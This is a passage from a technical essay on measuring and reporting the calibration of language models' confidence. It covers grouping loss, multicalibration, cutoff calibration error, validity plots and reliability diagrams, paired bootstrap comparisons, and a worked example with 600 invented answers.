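Statisticians call the hidden part the grouping loss. The remaining uncertainty, a(1 − a), is the sum of this loss, which measures variation between groups that share a confidence, and the irreducible uncertainty within those groups. In the dose example, the Brier score of 0.0475 consists of a calibration term of zero, a grouping loss of 0.0076 and irreducible uncertainty of 0.0399. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) generalizes this to any two levels of information, where the grouping term becomes the loss from using the coarser level.

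A real model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. The overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. When the results were split by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

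The estimates suggest that grouping was a secondary problem for the confidences that Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B stated in words. Across the two models and three kinds of question, the calibration part was roughly 10 to 370 times the grouping part. The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, and the models are old and small. Still, it makes sense that grouping matters most once the overall error is low. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that some image and text classifiers were well calibrated, in some cases only after recalibration, but still made very uneven errors across groups.

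Task difficulty probably causes some of this. A preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found models most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. In a test that mixes hard and easy tasks, these errors can cancel out among answers with the same stated confidence.

The groups may also be ones that nobody would think to check. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, trained a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct and calibrated it separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted confidence of 70% to 80%, mean confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6%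 elsewhere. These figures imply that about four in ten of the answers were in the group with 50.0% accuracy.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for such groups automatically. They train a network to place questions on a map so that neighbours tend to be wrong in the same direction, then average the mark minus the confidence over each neighbourhood. A penalty on isolated points keeps the network from fitting noise. On simulated data with three hidden clusters, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true local gaps. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, hidden regions of over- and underconfidence were common, though some models were overconfident throughout.

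### Requiring calibration within groups

The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups can overlap. In the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use, the average squared calibration gap within a group *g* must satisfy

$$\text{squared error within } g\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{\text{share of answers in } g}.$$

The allowance is looser for small groups, which matters when the dangerous topics are rare. The dose questions make up 5% of the answers, so their squared gap can be as large as 20α. Their gap is 0.38, which squares to 0.144, so the model passes with any α above 0.0072. Someone who cares about a rare group should set a limit for that group directly.

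Checking groups takes much more data than checking the average. If the 600 test answers cover ten topics equally, each topic has 60. The noise floor rises from 0.023 overall to about 0.07 within a topic. The certificate's margin rises from 0.050 for the sampled mix to 0.21 for each topic, because each topic has a tenth of the data and the evaluator has to divide the 5% error probability among ten bounds. Getting the margin back to 0.05 takes about 1,060 answers per topic. For a topic that makes up 5% of traffic, that means taking a random sample of about 21,000 answers or oversampling the topic.

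Training a predictor that meets the standard also takes a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error takes about eight times the data. Ordinary calibration needs only on the order of 1/ε² examples, because a constant prediction of the average outcome achieves it. The same is true of multicalibration with a short fixed list of groups, because the trainer can estimate one average for each combination of groups.

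Calibrating within groups can improve the predictions as well as the calibration. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the written reasoning to their topic groups, the Brier score fell by a further amount of between 4.5% and 15.0% on four benchmarks, and calibration by topic was similar. But no list of groups is complete, and as the groups get finer, calibration within all of them comes closer to requiring the true chance of success on every question, which no realistic test could verify.

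### Distance from calibration

Nobody can bound ECE without assumptions when a model's confidences vary continuously. Rossellini and colleagues want a measure that is both testable, meaning evaluators can estimate it from a sample, and actionable, meaning it limits the losses of someone who uses the confidences.

The distance from calibration, which is the average change needed to make the confidences perfectly calibrated, fails the second requirement. Their counterexample is the earlier model, which is right 75% of the time and states 74.9% confidence when right and 75.1% when wrong. Its distance from calibration is only about 0.001, but a user who accepts answers at a threshold of 75% reviews every correct answer and accepts every wrong one.

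If a review takes one minute and repairing a missed error takes four, that user spends 1.75 minutes per answer. Reviewing everything would take one minute per answer, and the best rereading, which accepts the answers at 74.9% and reviews the others, would take 0.25 minutes. The user's loss relative to the best rereading is 1.5 minutes per answer, or 0.375 in the theorem's units. This is almost exactly the ECE, so the ECE guarantee can't be tightened in general.

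### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues' own proposal adds up the signed gaps over a range of confidences and reports the worst range:

$$\text{cutoff error}=\max_{\text{ranges } I}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in I\}\big]\Big| .$$

For the 600 answers, the worst range of confidence runs from 0.70 to 1.00 and gives a cutoff error of 39/600, or 0.065. Cutoff error equals the maximum minus the minimum of the running total that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use. It never exceeds ECE and can be much smaller. If a model uses twenty confidence values equally often and its accuracy is alternately ten points above and ten points below its stated confidence, its ECE is 0.10 but its cutoff error is only 0.005.

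A small cutoff error gives a weaker guarantee. The user loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best monotone rereading, which never gives a higher stated confidence a lower number. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by noting that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, but language models can be less accurate when they state 100% confidence than when they state 90%. In the invented test, if a missed error took six minutes to repair, the best policy would be to accept answers at 0.90 and 0.95 and review those at 1.00, but the cutoff guarantee does not compare the user's loss with that policy's.

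Their theorem on estimation holds for any model and any source of questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from *n* answers is within

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

of the true cutoff error. The error shrinks with the square root of *n*, which is as fast as one could hope for. But with 2,500 answers, the size of Humanity's Last Exam, and δ = 0.05, the margin is 22.4/50, or about 0.45. The loss guarantee doubles it to 0.90, which is useless. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 200,000 answers.

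Most of that margin is unnecessary for a certificate. The 20 is there to cover estimates that are too high as well as too low, and a certificate only has to guard against estimates that are too low. The argument that gave the upper bound on ECE for models with few confidence values works here too, since the estimate is again never too low on average and replacing one answer again changes it by at most 2/*n*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

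$$\text{cutoff error}\;\le\;\text{estimate}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

With 2,500 answers the margin is 0.049, about a ninth of the published margin, and it holds even if every confidence is different. For the 600 invented answers, the bound on cutoff error is 0.065 + 0.100 = 0.165, and the loss guarantee is 0.33. The ECE certificate for the same answers was only slightly larger, at 0.168, and it covers every rereading, so cutoff error is worth certifying mainly when confidences are continuous.

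### A measure based on the decision loss

Bairaktari and colleagues object to the monotone restriction and instead assume that the user rounds each confidence before acting on it. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), has the user round randomly up or down to the nearest multiple of 1/*m*, with odds that keep the average the same. For a given *m*, the evaluator calculates roughly how much the user could lose by acting on the rounded confidences in the worst decision problem, allowing for gaps of up to 1/*m* that the rounding itself may cause. A finer grid reveals more loss but has a smaller rounding error, so SCDL sets *m* to the power of two that minimizes the larger of these quantities.

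A user who rounds in this way loses at most four times the SCDL, compared with any rereading, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. For the 600 answers, the best grid has steps of 1/64 and the SCDL is about 0.026, so the limit on the loss is 0.105. ECE gives a limit of 0.137 for the same decision problems. Both limits assume that the observed accuracies are the true ones.

Bairaktari and colleagues compare how fast the estimation error of each measure shrinks with the number of answers *n*:

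| Measure | Losses it limits | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision loss without rounding | all | does not shrink |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | all, if the user adjusts the confidences before acting | n^(−1/4) |
| Binned or smooth ECE | all, if the user rounds or adds noise | n^(−1/3) |
| Cutoff calibration error | against monotone rereadings | n^(−1/2) |
| SCDL | all, if the user rounds | n^(−1/2) times a logarithmic factor |

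In their simulations, cutoff error, ECE and SCDL all tracked a user's actual loss when higher predictions went with higher risks. When they reversed the predictions, cutoff error stopped tracking the loss, while ECE still tracked it closely and SCDL moderately well.

The published theorem for SCDL gives the rate only up to an unknown constant, so an evaluator can't use it to compute a certificate. For miscalibrated models the rate is (ln n)^1.5/√n. With 2,500 answers and the constant set to 1, it is 0.44, about the same as the published margin for cutoff error. If a model states only a few round values, the rounding is unnecessary, and an evaluator can bound its ECE with a margin of 0.049 at the same sample size.

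## What to print in the report: the number, the validity plot or both

Gupta and Ramdas say validity plots give "more information than an ECE estimate", which suggests printing the plot and dropping the number. Most developers print neither. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They want a calibration score with every benchmark result and a column for it on every major leaderboard. Because a column holds a number, their proposal would spread the figure that the validity plot is meant to improve on.

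### The case for replacing the number

The validity plot shows the ECE as the area above the curve, but readers can't measure that area by eye to the nearest hundredth. To tell whether the ECE is 0.068 or 0.055, they need the printed number, which takes up one line.

A better reason to prefer the plot is that it shows the tail. Readers can't tell from an ECE of 0.068 that the stated confidence is off by twenty points for 13% of the 600 invented answers. Even if the author also reported the largest gap, readers wouldn't know how many answers have it.

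The plot also supports usable statements, such as Gupta and Ramdas's statement that 90% of the test points are off by at most 0.04. This describes observed gaps, but readers will take it as a promise about future answers. Of the 600 answers, 87% were observed to be within 5 points, but a confidence band can certify only that 87% are within 26 points. An author who prints the first figure should print the second beside it.

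Finally, printing either the plot or the formula avoids confusion over the name "ECE", which different authors use for different formulas. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) use it for the average squared gap, while Gupta and Ramdas's version for squared gaps takes the square root of that average. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight each bin by its width instead of its share of the answers, so a bin with three answers can count as much as one with three hundred. The 600 answers therefore have four correct values of ECE: 0.068 with the usual formula, 0.007 with the average squared gap, 0.086 with its square root, and 0.022 with ten equal bins weighted by width.

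### The case for keeping it

Calibration error lets a report rank models, which validity plots can fail to do because two curves can cross. The ranking can also hold when the error values change with the binning rule. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a model's published confidences with two recalibrated versions under five binning rules. The error of the published confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but the three versions ranked in the same order under every rule.

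That comparison applied each rule to all three versions, but numbers from separate reports are less comparable. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's confidences are one of two or three values, so a small shift in the bin edges moves many answers to a different bin. An ECE of 0.100 in one report and 0.113 in another could therefore come from the same answers grouped into different numbers of bins.

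The number is also easier to bound. In the earlier example with six equally common values, certifying the whole curve took about eleven times as many answers as certifying the average to the same margin, so someone with a test of ordinary size can usually certify only the average.

A high calibration error is enough to show that a model is badly calibrated. If a model has an error of 50 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, readers don't need a plot to decide not to trust its confidence. But a low error can hide a bad tail, a small sample or a constant confidence. The report should therefore always print the number with its noise floor and bound, and include the validity plot whenever the number is low enough to reassure someone.

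### The counts behind both

The number and the plot come from the same small table, which lists how many answers the model gave at each stated confidence and how many of those were correct. A reliability diagram that shows the counts contains the whole table, so a reader can use it to work out the ECE, the validity plot, the noise floor, the bound, the Brier score and the AUROC.

The validity plot for the 600 answers would stay the same if the model's error at any of the five confidence values below 1.00 had the same size but the opposite direction. The model is underconfident at 0.50 and overconfident at the other four. Reversing these errors in different combinations gives 32 possible patterns with the same plot and ECE, and the model's accuracy ranges from 79.5% to 87.8% across them. The plot also shows shares instead of counts, so a test of 6,000 answers with the same proportions would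 give an identical plot, although its noise floor would be 0.007 instead of 0.023.

The diagram contains the validity plot only if it places each point at the mean confidence of its group. Gupta and Ramdas describe a common scheme that treats every confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 as 0.65. This scheme would move a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, a shift as large as most of the gaps in the invented test.

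Many published diagrams leave out the counts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the paper that popularized these diagrams for neural networks included a histogram of the confidences, but most later papers dropped it. It says that readers can't calculate the ECE from the diagram without the histogram, and that even with it, a diagram can give the wrong impression at first glance.

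On a reliability diagram of the invented test, the point for 40 answers at 0.50 looks as important as the point for 160 answers at 0.90, and readers have to combine two pictures to correct for this. The validity plot shows the same data with each confidence value weighted by its number of answers, and sorts the answers by how wrong the confidence was. This helps little with six values, which are easy to read in a table, but it helps more as the number of values grows. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, so tables for newer models may run to dozens of rows.

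Re-sorting also removes the shape of the curve. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the reliability diagram for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is nearly flat, which shows that the model's accuracy hardly depends on the confidence it states. A validity plot would show a range of gaps but not their cause.

### Bands, isotonic curves, running totals and ranks

Evaluators can add consistency bands or confidence intervals to a reliability diagram. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that a consistency band shows where a calibrated forecaster's points would be expected to fall. In the invented test, the band for the 40 answers with a stated confidence of 0.50 runs from about 0.35 to 0.65, and the observed accuracy of 0.55 is well inside it. A confidence interval around the observed point shows what the true accuracy could be, here about 0.38 to 0.71. With few answers, a point can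 easily fall inside the consistency band even if the model is poorly calibrated, so the confidence interval is the one to print with a claim of good calibration.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, remove the need to choose bins by assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Their CORP diagram uses isotonic regression to fit the best curve under this assumption, pooling neighbouring groups wherever observed accuracy falls. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that each flat stretch of the curve then acts as a bin determined by the data.

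This assumption distorts the plot for the invented test. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 at the top of the scale, so the method pools the last two groups and plots both at 0.867. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13 at 1.00 and grows from 5 points to 8 at 0.95. The ECE is still 0.068, so it doesn't reveal the distortion. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, add that a curve fitted this way is calibrated only on the answers used to fit it. They build intervals around it that remain valid for new cases.

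Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, avoids both bins and the assumption of a rising curve by plotting the running total whose range Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues report, with the answers in order of confidence. The slope over any stretch is the average calibration gap there. A triangle at the origin shows the scale of chance variation, with a height of

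$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(1-f_i)} ,$$

where f_i is the confidence stated on answer *i*. For the 600 answers the height is 0.013, and the line ends at −0.062, almost five times as far from zero. Over the last 80 answers, the slope is −0.20.

In Tygert's simulations with only 100 observations, the running total still showed roughly the right miscalibration at both ends of the scale, where the reliability diagrams had become hard to read. Tygert also warns against seeing miscalibration where there is none, because a random walk often appears to drift for short stretches. Stated confidences also produce ties. The 160 answers at 0.90 have no natural order, so the path through them depends on how the software breaks ties. Evaluators should draw a straight line for each stated value instead.

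Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE is a number with no plot. It also starts by sorting the answers by confidence, then multiplies each answer's error by its neighbour's:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-f_i)(y_{i+1}-f_{i+1}).$$

Here y_i is the mark. When two answers have the same confidence, their chance errors are independent, so the errors' contribution to the product averages to zero, leaving the squared gap. The method needs no bins, and its estimate is on average no larger than the true squared error.

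In tests on four sentiment classifiers, rankECE came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did. But Chatterjee and Barber used binned estimates that still contained the upward bias from noise, so rankECE's advantage over a debiased estimate would be smaller. When many answers share the same confidence, rankECE and the debiased estimate are nearly equal. For the 600 answers, rankECE averaged over all ways of breaking ties is 0.0056, the same as the debiased squared error to four decimal places.

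On average, rankECE can underestimate calibration error but not overestimate it, so a small value doesn't put an upper limit on the error unless the evaluator also limits how much the gap between confidence and accuracy rises and falls along the confidence scale. Even then, the published margin is so wide that an estimate of zero from 10,000 answers would guarantee only that the RMS error is at most about 0.17.

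| Display or measure | Shows most directly | Assumes | Result for the gap at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram with counts and intervals | Where the gaps are and their direction | Bins, or repeated values | 20 points, 80 answers |
| Validity plot | Share of answers with a gap of each size | Bins, or repeated values | 20 points, 13% of answers, location hidden |
| CORP diagram | A rising curve without chosen bins | Accuracy never falls as confidence rises | 13 points |
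| Running total | Stretches of over- or underconfidence | Straight lines across tied values | Slope of −0.20 |
| rankECE | Average squared gap | Limited movement of the gap, if used as a bound | Hidden in the average |

The plain reliability diagram with counts is the best of these plots to print first when stated confidences cluster. If confidences rarely repeat, the running total is more useful.

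### What clinical researchers print

Medical researchers have published risk predictions for decades, and guidance in the field favours plots and intervals over a single score. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and consider plots. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* warns that summary numbers don't show the direction of errors. It recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome.

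The direction of miscalibration matters to doctors because overstated risk harms patients who are treated unnecessarily, while understated risk harms sick patients who go untreated. It also matters to a team that skips review of confident answers, because underconfidence wastes some reviewing time and overconfidence lets errors through.

Clinical researchers don't treat any one plot as sufficient. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) shows binned, smoothed and cumulative plots of the same predictions side by side. It jointly tests whether the average prediction matches the overall event rate and whether the cumulative curve strays too far, because a model can be right on average but wrong for its lowest and highest predictions.

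Language model evaluators can borrow most of this, especially printing results for subgroups. But clinical studies usually examine a few models at length, while a leaderboard compares dozens. Readers can't compare dozens of plots, which is another reason to keep a number in the report.

### Comparing two models

A fair comparison of ECEs uses the same questions for each. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* illustrates this, although it compares two confidence signals instead of two models. On all available data, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.036 across 1,166 questions, and agreement between samples had an ECE of 0.043 across 2,451. On the 842 questions with every signal available, the ECEs were 0.037 and 0.070, and the difference grew from 0.007 to 0.034.

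The evaluator should also group both models' answers the same way. In the earlier example, one perfectly calibrated model spread 500 answers over five confidence values and the other over twenty. Grouped by exact value, their expected ECEs are 0.032 and 0.064, so the second looks twice as bad only because its scale is finer. Rounding both models' confidences to the same few values first removes most of this problem. Models with different accuracies will still have different noise floors, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues warned about raw estimates, so the evaluator should print both floors.

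An interval for the difference then takes four steps.

1. Fix the questions, the prompt and the bins before marking any answers.
2. Compute each model's calibration error and subtract one from the other.
3. Draw a new sample of questions with replacement, keep both models' answers to each question drawn, and compute the difference again.
4. Repeat the third step a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

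*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this paired bootstrap for comparing average scores when answers are not simply marked right or wrong, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) describes it for any metric. Pairing helps because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and taking the difference between their scores removes that shared difficulty.

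Calibration error needs more care than an average score because, as Sun and colleagues found, bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the error is small. In the example with five and twenty values, noise from resampling would shift the average difference from 0.032 to about 0.045, and the interval would often exclude zero even though neither model has any calibration error. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such intervals can exclude the estimate from the full data. If the estimate is outside the interval or close to its edge, bias is probably distorting the comparison, and the evaluator should use fewer groups or compare Brier scores, which don't have this bias.

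When the interval for the difference in calibration between two models includes zero, reports usually call the result a tie. That is right for a ranking, but it doesn't mean that the models are equally well calibrated. The clinical study *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses better labels. It sets a margin for a meaningful difference and calls one method better or worse only if the whole interval lies beyond that margin. It calls the methods equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, and calls any other result inconclusive.

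The difference between the best and worst signals in the unmatched comparison above had an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. The signals would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.03, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.02, so the evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the interval.

Even a clear difference is established only for the prompt used to measure it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models on five benchmarks with five prompt versions and found that conclusions about reliability can change with the evaluation procedure.

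### A complete entry for the 600 answers

The entry below puts these recommendations together. The details of the sampling, marking and prompt are invented, like the answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The answer the model has just given is correct |
| Model | Exact version, with the temperature and reasoning budget that customers get |
| Prompt | Printed in full; asks for an answer, then a whole number from 0 to 100 |
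| Sample | 600 questions drawn at random from one month of product traffic, no rewordings, one answer each, no unreadable replies |
| Marking | Two people, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Correct answers at each confidence | 0.50: 22 of 40; 0.70: 39 of 60; 0.80: 76 of 100; 0.90: 136 of 160; 0.95: 144 of 160; 1.00: 64 of 80 |
| Estimated ECE | 0.068, grouped by exact value and weighted by number of answers |
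| Noise floor | 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.008 |
| Upper bound on the ECE | 0.168 with 95% confidence, for questions from the same source |
| Average overconfidence | 6 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 9 |
| Validity plot | Observed: 17% of answers within 0.04, 87% within 0.05, all within 0.20. Certified for this mix of confidences: 53% within 0.14, 87% within 0.26 |
| Reliability diagram | Six points with counts and intervals; five below the diagonal, and the point at 1.00 farthest from it |
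| Discrimination | AUROC 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.69; Brier score 0.156, against 0.159 for a constant 0.80 |

The entry should include the prompt word for word. *ConfidenceBench* prints its prompt, which explains that 25 means a random guess among four options and includes a sample reply with a probability of 75. Either detail might make a model favour particular values, and readers can allow for that only if they see the wording.

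These results support some sentences and not others that sound much like them.

| The evidence permits | The evidence does not permit |
|---|---|
| "On questions like these, the calibration error is at most 0.17, with 95% confidence." | "The calibration error is below 0.07." |
| "The model is overconfident on average." | "Apart from its 100% answers, the model is well calibrated." |
| "When the model stated certainty, it was right on 64 of 80 questions." | "The model is right 80% of the time when it states certainty." |
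| "In this test, 87% of answers had an observed gap of at most 5 points." | "The model's confidence is within 5 points on 87% of questions." |
| "Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones weakly." | "Answers with at least 95% confidence can skip review." |

The sentence about certainty needs the counts because 80 answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the intervals for all six confidence values are to be correct at once with 95% confidence, the true accuracy at 1.00 is between about 65% and 91%, so the model is overconfident there by at least nine points. The same intervals allow gaps of up to 26 points at the other values, so they don't support the claim that the model is well calibrated elsewhere.

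A published calibration claim is weak if it has any of these faults:

- It gives a calibration error without the number of answers, the formula or the grouping rule.
- It offers "no significant miscalibration" as reassurance and gives no upper limit.
- The reliability diagram has no counts.
- It says nothing about discrimination, so a constant confidence could have scored as well.
- It ranks models by small differences without an interval for the difference.
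- It leaves out the prompt, or the number of replies that the evaluators discarded.
- It quotes one point from a validity plot, and the authors chose the tolerance after seeing the results.
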